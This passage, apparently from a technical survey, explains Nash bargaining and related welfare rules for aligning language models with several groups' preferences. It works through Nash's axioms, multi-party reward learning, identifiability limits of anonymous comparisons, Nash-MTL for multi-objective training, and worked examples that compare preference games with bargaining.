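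The outcome depends on the parties' weights as well as their utilities. In the earlier £100 example, where the second person has £20 to fall back on, equal weights give each person a gain of £40. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give the first person a gain of £60 and the second a gain of £20. Choosing who counts as a party also affects the weights. If all parties are weighted equally and a developer divides one group into three parties with the same views, that group has three times the weight of any other party.

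No choice of disagreement point is neutral. Developers could use the utility each party gets from the current model, which guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than now. But this favours parties that the current model already serves well, just as the £20 favoured the second person. If one party already has its ideal model, no policy can improve things for everyone, so there is nothing to bargain over. Developers could instead use the utility each party gets when the model refuses to answer, but a refusal may harm one party and not another. A party that can influence what happens without a deal also has a reason to make that outcome worse for the others.

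### Nash's four conditions

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions, and no other rule meets them all.

- **Efficiency.** The parties never settle for an outcome if another feasible one is better for both. This rules out leaving £10 of the £100 unclaimed.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they get equal utilities. This rules out always favouring the first party.
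- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero of one party's utility, and converting its disagreement utility in the same way, does not change the agreement. This rules out maximising the total and equalising the gains, because both depend on the units.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options that the parties did not choose become unavailable, the agreement stays the same. This rules out letting an unused option affect the split.

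The last condition is the easiest to dispute. Suppose two people are splitting £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, and a new regulation caps the second person's share at £50. Nash's rule gives them £50 each with or without the cap. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which meets the other three conditions, makes each person's gain proportional to the most that person could get. It gives them £50 each without the cap, but £67 and £33 with it. Anyone who thinks the cap should weaken the second person's claim will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

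The proof that only the product survives is short. Take any bargaining problem and find the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains. By scale invariance, we can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have a total above 2. If one did, it would have the form (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* above zero. The parties could agree on it with a small probability *t* and on (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their gains would be

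$$(1+ta)(1+tb) = 1 + t(a+b) + t^2ab.$$

For small *t* this is more than 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the outcome with the largest product. Suppose instead that every split with a total of at most 2 is feasible. This larger problem is symmetric, so the symmetry and efficiency axioms select (1, 1). The original problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so the independence axiom selects (1, 1) there too.

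The weighted product drops the symmetry condition. If every party must gain something, the other conditions still lead to a product, but they do not determine the weights.

### Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare

Many papers on language models maximise Nash welfare, the product or geometric mean of the parties' utilities. This is equivalent to Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero. The two usual alternatives are utilitarian welfare (the average utility) and egalitarian welfare (the utility of the worst-off party).

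| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | **12** | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **28** |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |

The utilitarian rule picks X, the Nash rule Y and the egalitarian rule Z. If we measure party 2's utility in units a third of the size, its utilities triple. The totals for X, Y and Z become 16, 19 and 20, so the utilitarian rule switches to Z. The lower of the two parties' utilities becomes 6, 7 and 5, so the egalitarian rule switches to Y. Every product triples, so the Nash rule still picks Y.

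The Nash rule is sensitive instead to adding a constant to everyone's utility while leaving the disagreement point at zero. If we add 10, the products become 240, 238 and 225, and the Nash rule switches to X, while the other two rules keep their original choices. As the constant grows, the Nash rule behaves more like the utilitarian one, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over a range that is narrow compared with its distance from zero.

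Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place all three rules in one family:

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

where *M* is the number of parties. Setting α to 1 gives utilitarian welfare, letting it approach 0 gives Nash welfare, and letting it fall towards minus infinity gives egalitarian welfare. Within this family, only the Nash rule ignores the units of each party's utility, and only the utilitarian rule ignores the zeros. A developer who doubts that the groups' utilities share a common unit therefore has a reason to use the Nash rule, but then has to justify the zeros.

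### Learning a reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues first circulated their paper in March 2024 and revised it in 2026. They study how to learn several parties' utilities from a fixed set of comparisons and choose one policy for everyone. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, the annotator's choice and a label for the party the annotator represents. A party can be one person or a group with many annotators.

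Within each party, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Party *m*'s reward for response *a* to prompt *s* is

$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(s,a) + C_0.$$

Here φ(*s*, *a*) is a list of *d* features of the response, which could come from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. The list $\theta_m$ measures how much the party cares about each feature, and $C_0$ is a constant.

Fitting every party separately would take a lot of data, so Zhong and colleagues use a shared low-rank reward model, in which they assume that all the $\theta_m$ are combinations of the same *r* basic directions. With 24 parties and 24 features, separate fits require 576 numbers. If three directions are enough, 72 numbers describe the directions and another 72 describe how much each party cares about them. Comparisons from every party help to estimate the directions, but each party keeps its own preferences.

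The second stage allows for errors in these estimates. For each party, the algorithm collects all the values of $\theta_m$ that fit the data reasonably well. It then scores each policy by its Nash welfare under the worst of these values:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M} \big(\text{party } m\text{'s average reward under } \theta_m\big)^{1/M}.$$

The algorithm selects the policy with the highest score. A policy that relies on responses the annotators rarely compared gets a low score, because many different rewards for those responses would fit the data. This pessimism keeps the algorithm from selecting a policy because of a chance overestimate of its reward.

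The main theorem bounds the welfare lost by choosing from data instead of from the true rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons from each party. $C^*$ is large when the data say little about the responses that the best policy would give. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound. The term with *d* shrinks as the number of parties grows, because they share the cost of learning the directions. Zhong and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can have a loss that shrinks faster than $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$, so their bound may be too large by a factor of about $\sqrt r$.

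The same bound holds for the utilitarian and egalitarian versions, so according to this theory, none of the three rules needs less data than the others. A related theorem shows that the chosen policy is nearly Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative can raise one party's utility by more than a small fraction without lowering another's. The bound on that fraction, however, is *M* times as large as the bound above.

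These theorems cover only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. Nash's argument allowed the parties to toss a coin, and language models can also randomize by sampling. With only one prompt and two parties who want opposite responses, a deterministic policy can satisfy only one of them. The theorems also assume that the parties answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that methods like theirs need not be strategyproof, so a party may gain by misreporting its preferences.

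### The simulation

The main simulation has three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 parties in three groups of eight. Each group values its favourite response at about 3, and the other groups value that response slightly below zero. A fourth response is a compromise worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to everyone. The ninth is worth −1 to everyone, and annotators compare each of the other eight with it. Half the parties provide *n* comparisons and half 2*n*, where *n* ranges from 150 to 3,000. Zhong and colleagues repeated each setting 100 times.

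Reward estimates were more accurate with shared directions than with separate fits. Sharing reduced the average error from 0.622 to 0.399 at *n* = 150, and from 0.225 to 0.119 at *n* = 3,000. The pessimistic Nash method also came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than separate fits or pooled reward models at every sample size. The pooled models, which ignore the party labels, fell short of that welfare even with the largest datasets.

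With the paper's reward values and unlimited data, a pooled model ranks the compromise first on every prompt, which gives the three groups average rewards of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. The best Nash policy instead gives each group its favourite response on one of the three prompts. The groups then get 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58, so two of them gain and none loses. Nash welfare improves by only about 0.06 on a base of 9.2, though the base is that high mainly because the constant $C_0$ adds 8.5 to every reward.

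This is evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated parties do share three directions and follow Bradley–Terry. The simulation did not involve a language model, and it had only 729 possible policies, so the computer could check them all. For a language model, Zhong and colleagues suggest an approximate search with policy gradients, but they have not tried it.

### The constant as a choice of zero point

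The constant $C_0$ cancels when an annotator compares two responses, so it cannot be estimated from comparison data. Zhong and colleagues set it high enough to keep every party's utility positive, as the geometric mean requires. They note that a different $C_0$ can lead to a different policy and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen in advance. The constant sets the disagreement point, where every party gets $-C_0$ on the scale of the rewards without the constant.

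Their simulation shows how much this can matter. The table gives the best deterministic Nash policy for three values of the constant that the theory allows. The rewards exclude the constant.

| $C_0$ | Best Nash policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (used in the paper) | Each group's favourite on one prompt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 20 | Group 1's favourite on two prompts, group 3's on one | 2.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
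| 50 | Group 1's favourite on all three prompts | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

When the constant is 50, the Nash rule chooses the same policy as the utilitarian rule. The comparisons would be identical in all three rows, so the developer's choice of constant alone determines whether groups 2 and 3 get anything they like.

A shared constant also weakens scale invariance. If one party's annotators answer more consistently than the other parties' annotators, Bradley–Terry fitting gives that party larger rewards, but $C_0$ stays the same. To keep the invariance, a developer has to rescale the party's zero point along with its rewards. The appendix to *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives a bargaining version that allows this by subtracting a separate disagreement utility for each party. With the ninth response as the disagreement point in the simulation, the best policy is again the one in the first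 row.

### What anonymous comparisons hide

Bargaining between groups requires labels that identify which party each preference came from, and preference datasets often lack them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically discard annotator identities, so each person may contribute only one anonymous choice.

Suppose people choose between formal and informal answers. In one population, nobody cares about the difference and everyone picks at random. In another, half strongly prefer formal answers and half strongly prefer informal ones. Both populations split 50–50, so a dataset with one anonymous choice per person looks the same in either case.

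Having more people or more varied prompts does not solve the problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the population has preferences β and the other half has the exact opposite, −β. The vote between any two responses is then even. This is true for every β, so we cannot learn from the data what people disagree about or how strongly.

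Nash welfare depends on this information. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have an average of 2, but the geometric mean is 2 for the first and only 1.73 for the second. A vote between them would tie, just as it would if both were worth 2 to everyone and had equal Nash welfare.

Even the average reward can be impossible to recover from anonymous votes. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by a reward gap of 1, and the rest prefer B by a gap of 4. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins about 52% of the votes, although B has the higher average reward. If everyone preferred A by a gap of 0.07, A would still win about 52%, but it would also have the higher average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves in general that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average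 reward when people's preferences differ.

Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the result above, but their assumptions are different. They describe each person's tastes by a vector of length 1, so people can want different things but everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. They also let the developer choose comparisons that test any combination of features. With these assumptions, counting votes over enough different comparisons reveals the average utility. The count still doesn't show how widely utilities are spread around that average, so it cannot identify Nash welfare.

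Party labels avoid the problem only if the members of each party agree. If half of a party strongly prefers formal answers and the other half strongly prefers informal ones, the method of Zhong and colleagues will treat the party as indifferent. Split votes may also overstate disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people or comes from forcing them to choose when they have no clear preference.

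### Asking each person for a little more

Asking each person twice can distinguish the two populations in the formality example. Suppose each person in the divided population prefers one style by a reward gap of 4, and so chooses it 98% of the time. About 96% of the divided population will then give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the indifferent population. The dataset has to record that both answers came from the same person, but it doesn't need names or group labels.

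Ge and colleagues prove that two different comparisons per person can identify the entire distribution of preferences in their model. For each pair of comparisons, the developer records the share of people who answer yes to both. Averaging these shares over many random pairs shows which tastes tend to occur together and how much utilities vary. The result also holds when people answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

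A choice among three responses can also be enough. If we add a neutral answer to the formal and informal ones, and nobody cares about formality, each answer gets a third of the votes. In the divided population, if each person rates the neutral answer halfway between the other two, it gets only about 12% of the votes and the others get about 44% each. Votes between any two of these answers would still split evenly in both populations. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such three-way choice per person can identify the distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for best-of-three questions in a different model.

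| Data from each person | What the data can identify | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Average utility | Linear utilities, equally strong preferences overall, freely chosen comparisons |
| Two comparisons | Full distribution of preferences | Same as above |
| One answer to "do you strongly prefer this?" | Full distribution | Same, plus control over how far apart the two responses are and a suitable threshold for "strongly" |
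| One choice among three | Full distribution | Linear rewards, Bradley–Terry-style choices, sufficiently varied responses |

The table assumes an unlimited number of people, and the numbers needed in practice can be huge. Nash welfare is the average of a logarithm, which Ge and colleagues approximate by a polynomial. To evaluate it, they need the average of people's utilities, of their squares, and so on up to the *k*th power. If the highest possible utility is *ρ* times the lowest, the error in the average logarithm is at most

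$$\frac{\sqrt{\rho}-1}{k+1}\Big(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{\rho}+1}\Big)^k.$$

With *ρ* at 9, the bound is 0.17 for *k* = 2 and 0.025 for *k* = 4, which would mean an error of about 2.5% in the geometric mean. But with ten features, estimating the fourth power is far harder from two comparisons per person than from four: ignoring unknown constants, the bound on the number of people needed is over two billion times larger. These bounds are upper limits, so a better method might need far fewer people.

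The choice of zero point also affects how hard the estimate is. If some people's utilities are close to zero, *ρ* becomes very large and the approximation needs many more powers. Adding a large constant to everyone's utility makes the estimate easy, but only because the Nash rule then behaves almost like the utilitarian one.

Developers might also learn how strongly people feel without asking them more questions. Halpern and colleagues point to recent work on response times, which can carry information that the choice alone does not. If people decide faster when they feel strongly, response times could help distinguish a divided population, which would answer quickly, from an indifferent one. Developers would have to account for the length of the responses being compared, since longer ones take more time to read.

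If a dataset links several answers to each annotator but has no party labels, a developer may be able to infer the parties. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a model, one for each presumed type of annotator. Their algorithm estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to that copy's type, and repeats both steps. To combine the copies into one policy, they minimise the largest loss to any type relative to its own ideal policy. A developer could instead maximise a Nash product, after choosing a weight and a disagreement point for each inferred type.

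## Bargaining between training objectives

A developer may want one model to answer both correctly and briefly. Each aim has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The losses can be treated as the parties to a Nash bargain, with the next small change to the model's parameters as the agreement. In reinforcement learning, rewards take the place of losses.

A developer could combine this kind of bargaining with a preference game in the same training run, for example by training a model through self-play and using a bargaining rule to combine the self-play loss with a safety loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) already combines conflicting objectives while training on pairwise preferences, though not with a Nash rule.

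### Nash-MTL: agreeing on a step

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-MTL, a method for training a network on several tasks at once. Each task *i* has a gradient $g_i$, which lists how fast the task's loss rises as each parameter increases. Training subtracts a joint update Δ from the parameters. If the update is small, task *i*'s loss falls by about the inner product $g_i \cdot \Delta$, which Nash-MTL uses as the task's utility. The feasible set contains every update up to a fixed length. The disagreement point is Δ = 0, where every task's utility is zero.

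The Nash solution maximises the sum of $\log(g_i \cdot \Delta)$. If an update helps every task, a longer one in the same direction helps them all more, so the best update has the full permitted length. It must also point the same way as the gradient of this sum, or turning it slightly would raise the sum. That gradient is the sum of $g_i/(g_i \cdot \Delta)$. Apart from its length, the update is therefore

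$$\Delta = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{g_i \cdot \Delta}.$$

Each task's weight is the reciprocal of what it gains from the step. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha,$$

where the columns of *G* are the gradients and the reciprocal applies to each entry separately. The matrix $G^\top G$ contains the inner products between the gradients, so it has only one row and column per task however large the network is.

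Suppose two gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 10. The equations become $\alpha_1 = 1/\alpha_1$ and $100\alpha_2 = 1/\alpha_2$, so $\alpha = (1, 0.1)$. Each task then contributes a step of length 1, whereas in a plain sum of the gradients the second task contributes ten times as much as the first. The table compares the two updates after scaling both to length 1.

| Update | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss | Total | Product |
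|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.10 | 9.95 | **10.05** | 0.99 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.71 | 7.07 | 7.78 | **5.00** |

The plain sum is the utilitarian choice because it gives the largest total fall in loss. Nash-MTL gives each task 71% of the fall that a step chosen for that task alone would achieve, so the two losses fall by different amounts. The plain sum gives the tasks 10% and 99.5%. Dividing the second loss by ten would change the plain-sum update but not the direction of the Nash-MTL update. Navon and colleagues consider this scale invariance the least natural of Nash's conditions for multi-task learning, but argue that it keeps one large gradient from dominating.

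With only two tasks, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. With three or more, the angles between the gradients also affect the weights. A task gets more weight if the other gradients conflict with its own and less if they already help it.

Equal treatment makes little sense when one task is the goal and the others support it. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, therefore use the weighted Nash product, which changes the equation to $G^\top G\,\alpha = p/\alpha$, where *p* lists the tasks' bargaining weights. In the example above, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would make the first task's contribution twice as long as the second's. Their method learns *p* during training from the main task's loss on held-out data.

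### A new bargain at every step

Navon and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the losses converge to those of a Pareto stationary point, where no direction reduces every loss to first order. If the losses are convex, the point is Pareto efficient. They assume that until training reaches such a point, no gradient is a linear combination of the others. The theorem does not determine which efficient point training reaches.

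In Nash-MTL, the disagreement point moves with the model, so a task's weight depends only on its gain from the current step. By contrast, when a policy maximises the Nash product of groups' utilities, a group's weight falls as its total gain grows.

Bargaining over each update can lead to a different final model than bargaining once over the final losses. Suppose a model has two parameters, and each task's loss is the squared distance from that task's ideal setting. The ideal settings are 4 apart, and the model starts 3 from the first and 5 from the second. With very small steps, Nash-MTL shortens both distances at the same rate, so training stops on the line between the ideal settings, 1 from the first and 3 from the second. A single Nash bargain over the final losses, with the starting model as the disagreement point, would choose a point on that line about 1.2 from the first.

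### Results from 2022

Navon and colleagues compared Nash-MTL with other ways of combining tasks. The table shows average performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

| Benchmark | Plain sum of losses | Nash-MTL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9: 11 properties of molecules | 177.6% worse | 62.0% worse | 77.2% worse |
| NYUv2: three tasks on indoor images | 5.6% worse | 4.0% better | 0.8% better |
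| Cityscapes: two tasks on street images | 22.6% worse | 6.8% worse | 5.9% worse |

Much of the improvement on QM9 may come from ignoring the scale of the losses. Training on the sum of their logarithms, which also ignores scale but doesn't account for how the gradients interact, performed 77.8% worse than training separate networks.

On ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate networks and 49% for ordinary training of a shared network. Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per episode, against 7.3 for ordinary training. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87%.

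### Rewards as the parties

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tried Nash-MTL and eight other existing methods on language models. In their main test, the bargaining parties are three rewards for the accuracy, clarity and conciseness of answers to maths problems. Each reward's utility is the inner product of its gradient with the joint update. The fallback is to leave the model unchanged.

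They describe Nash-MTL on top of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. In each round, the method computes a separate gradient for every reward, solves approximately for α and caps each weight at 1,000. They used a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, for their main runs and repeated the maths test with GRPO.

Lu and Jiang looked for interference, where one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy under Nash-MTL fell at least ten percentage points from its peak while clarity and conciseness improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, all three objectives improved under Nash-MTL, but an equally weighted sum of the rewards still caused interference. With GRPO, every method interfered with accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

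The gradients in these experiments rarely conflicted, and they became nearly orthogonal as training went on. Nash-MTL does little more than put such gradients on the same scale. In theory, a small enough Nash-MTL step improves every objective, so the fall in accuracy must come from something the theory leaves out, such as noise in gradients estimated from a few sampled responses, or differences between training and test problems.

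A second test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following constraints | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

Nash-MTL did slightly better on conciseness, but its helpfulness varied so much between runs that the simple sum looks like the safer choice here.

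### Sentences as the parties

*S2T-RLHF* uses the same equation to assign credit within a single answer. RLHF's reward model gives the whole answer one score, so it is unclear which sentences contributed to it. *S2T-RLHF* therefore treats the sentences as the bargaining parties.

For each sentence, the method makes up to three copies with one word missing. It measures how each deletion changes the reward and the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these changes it estimates an influence vector $v_i$, the direction in which changing the sentence's meaning would raise the reward. The sentence's utility is the inner product of $v_i$ with a weighted sum of all the influence vectors, and the weights β solve

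$$M\beta = 1/\beta,$$

where *M* contains the inner products between the vectors. There is no explicit disagreement point, so the fallback is in effect zero utility, with a tiny floor to keep the logarithms defined. Each sentence receives a share of the reward in proportion to its utility, and a small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens.

The same equation therefore has a different effect here. If two influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 10, β is again (1, 0.1), but the utilities are 1 and 10, so the second sentence gets 91% of the reward. Applying Nash's rule to the reward itself, with a fallback of zero for both sentences, would give each sentence half. *S2T-RLHF* uses the formula as a convenient way to divide credit rather than for its meaning in game theory.

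In experiments with Gemma-2-9B, the full method won 53.3% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 38.3%. When every sentence received an equal share, it won 51.4% and lost 38.8%, so most of the advantage did not depend on bargaining. The training objective also fluctuated less from step to step with the Nash shares, but the difference was smaller than the reported spread of either result. The full method took 21.2 seconds per training step, including 8.8 seconds to estimate the sentences' influence and 0.12 seconds to solve the bargaining equation. Ordinary RLHF took 11.7 seconds per step.

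### Experts as the parties

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) merges them using a shared base expert, which is updated from layer to layer. The bargaining parties are the other experts. Each one's utility is the inner product of the update with the difference between its parameters and the base expert's, so utility is higher when the update moves the base expert further in that expert's direction. The fallback is to leave the base expert unchanged. The merging weights solve the Nash-MTL equation, with these differences in place of gradients. The utilities don't use preference data or task loss.

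The method improved on an earlier one that averages the experts' differences, but often only slightly. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.8%. On the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-MoE with its standard routing, scores rose from 44.85 to 44.92 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 16.63 to 16.77 on the maths test GSM8K.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried the average merge as the disagreement point. Because the scores changed by no more than about 0.04 points, they conclude that the gains come from the bargaining weights, not the choice of disagreement point. But many of the gains on this model were only about 0.1 points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of the disagreement point. They also describe the remaining computational problem as solving a "Nash equilibrium", although their method computes a bargaining solution.

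### Where the method breaks down

Nash-MTL becomes unstable when gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The table shows this for two gradients of length 1, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

| Cosine | Weight on each gradient | Share of the gain from each task's own best step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 71% |
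| −0.9 | 3.2 | 22% |
| −0.99 | 10 | 7% |
| −0.9999 | 100 | 0.7% |

As the conflict worsens, the weights grow and the benefit almost disappears, but the update stays the same length before scaling by the learning rate. Most of each gradient cancels out, and the large weights magnify any errors in the gradient estimates. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no update helps both tasks and the equation has no solution.

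An objective's weight also becomes large when its gradient is small. The gradient of an objective close to its maximum may be mostly noise, but scale invariance lets it affect the update as much as a large gradient would. A gradient of length 0.001 at right angles to the others gets a weight of 1,000, which is the cap Lu and Jiang used. If the Nash solution requires a weight above the cap, the capped update no longer matches that solution and again depends on the scale of the rewards. Navon and colleagues' convergence theorem handles growing weights by shrinking the steps, but Lu and Jiang kept the learning rate constant.

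Nearly parallel gradients cause a different problem. Suppose a developer adds two rewards that both measure brevity, and a third whose gradient is at right angles to theirs. Brevity gets 82% of the gain it would get from its own best step, and the third reward gets 58% of its own. With a single brevity reward, each would get 71%. Counting the same aim twice gives it extra bargaining power, just as splitting one group of people into several parties does.

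Computing a separate gradient for each objective also takes a lot of computation and memory. For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes such methods as too resource-intensive to use at this scale and proposes PAMA, a less demanding method that avoids computing separate gradients. In Lu and Jiang's maths tests, however, neither Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base nor Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned when trained with PAMA.

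A perfectly balanced update may still be unfair to the people who use the model. In Lu and Jiang's instruction-following test, "helpfulness" is a word count capped at 150, so balancing it against conciseness shows little about whether the model helped anyone. A reward model trained on people's pooled judgements would measure helpfulness better, but a minority would still have no party of its own in the bargaining. Even if each group of users had a separate loss, balanced steps would not guarantee a balanced outcome. In the example with two ideal settings, training ended three times as far from one ideal as from the other.

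## The same population under both rules

The preference game and the bargaining rule can produce very different policies for the same people. The five cases below use invented numbers and are small enough to solve by hand. Each has a single prompt, and utilities run from 0 to 1. The disagreement point is zero for everyone, so a person who never gets a response they value does no better than if bargaining had failed. When people compare two responses, they always choose the one they value more.

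### Case 1: a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people want response A and 40% want response B. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from the response they want and 0 from the other.

In the game, let one policy answer A with probability *p* and its opponent with probability *q*. When both give the same response, each wins half the time. When they differ, the policy that answered A wins 60% of the votes. Averaging over the four combinations gives

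$$\tfrac12 pq + 0.6\,p(1-q) + 0.4\,(1-p)q + \tfrac12(1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 0.1(p-q).$$

Raising *p* wins more votes whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium policy always answers A.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider a population split almost evenly between two responses, with ½ + ε on one side and ½ − ε on the other. Without a penalty, RLHF and the preference game both always return the majority's response, however small ε is. If a few people change their minds and the majority flips, the policy switches entirely to the other response. In the near-even cycle that Munos and colleagues studied, by contrast, RLHF jumped but the equilibrium changed smoothly.

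Now let each person be a party to a bargain. Out of 100 people, 60 have an average utility of *p* and 40 have 1 − *p*, so the Nash product is $p^{60}(1-p)^{40}$. Taking the hundredth root gives $p^{0.6}(1-p)^{0.4}$, which has its maximum at the same *p*. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{0.6}{p} = \frac{0.4}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.6.$$

The rooted product is 0.500 at *p* = 0.5, 0.510 at 0.6 and 0.499 at 0.7. The game's answer, *p* = 1, scores 0, the lowest possible, because it leaves 40 people with nothing.

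*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes these two answers as natural extremes for a choice between two options. One is majority rule, which the game follows. The other is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite option. Bargaining among individuals gives the same result as random dictatorship here, but by maximising a product.

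We can also think of the 60–40 lottery as giving each of the 100 people control of 1% of the probability. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) calls a distribution decomposable if people could produce it by each assigning their own share to options they value. Here, only the 60–40 lottery is decomposable. Always answering A would require 40 people to assign their shares to a response that has no value to them.

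Kim and colleagues also tested the game on 1,297 people's real rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided the policy's probability by the share of people who ranked it first, and they used the lowest ratio to measure proportionality. A policy that matched the shares exactly would score 1. The game and RLHF both scored 0, so each left out at least one film that was somebody's favourite. Both did well by the usual measure, winning 77% and 78% of comparisons with a policy that picked films at random.

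#### People or groups as parties

If the two camps are the parties and have equal weight, the product becomes $p^{0.5}(1-p)^{0.5}$, which is largest at *p* = 0.5, so the minority has as much influence as the majority. If the B camp counts as two parties, the product is $p^{1/3}(1-p)^{2/3}$ and A's share falls to a third.

The individual version is the same as a bargain between two camps with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) is the classic reference for this link between unequal weights and repeated copies of a player. The egalitarian rule gives 50–50 here whether the parties are people or camps, because the number of people in each camp doesn't affect it. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) point out in *Fair mixing* that this rule treats a unanimous group exactly like a single person, so someone who shares another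 voter's preferences could stay at home without affecting the result.

Developers can also count groups equally in a preference game. For preferences that may contain cycles, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' pairwise preferences with equal weight and look for the equilibrium of the resulting game. If the two camps are the parties, A and B tie, so every policy is an equilibrium.

#### The value of the other response

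The 60–40 answer also depends on the less preferred response being worth nothing. Suppose it is worth 0.5 instead, with the disagreement point still at zero. People in the A camp then have an average utility of 0.5 + 0.5*p*, and people in the B camp have 1 − 0.5*p*. The condition for the maximum is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.5+0.5p} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.5p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.8.$$

When the less preferred response is worth two thirds or more, bargaining always returns A, as the game does. The minority loses so little from getting A that giving B some probability no longer raises the product.

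### Case 2: adding a compromise

If we add a response C that everyone ranks second, the 60% rank the responses A, C, B, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. C also beats B with 60%.

An opponent that answers A with probability *q* wins

$$\tfrac12 q + 0.4(1-q)$$

of the votes against a policy that always answers A. This is less than ½ unless *q* is 1. Always answering A is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one because every other policy loses to it.

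For bargaining we also need to know how much C is worth. With three responses, a simple test is easier than searching through every lottery. Let $w_i$ be group *i*'s share of the population, $U_i$ its average utility under the current lottery and $u_i(y)$ its utility from response *y*. Give each response the score

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{u_i(y)}{U_i}.$$

Moving a little probability from the whole lottery to *y* increases the Nash product if this score is above 1 and reduces it if the score is below 1. The logarithm of the product is concave, so a lottery that no small move can improve is the best overall. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery under which no response scores above 1. Aziz and colleagues use the same inequality in their proofs.

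Suppose C is worth 0.8 to everyone, and try the policy that always answers C. Both groups then have a utility of 0.8.

- A scores 0.6 × 1/0.8 = 0.75.
- B scores 0.4 × 1/0.8 = 0.5.
- C scores 0.6 × 0.8/0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8/0.8 = 1.

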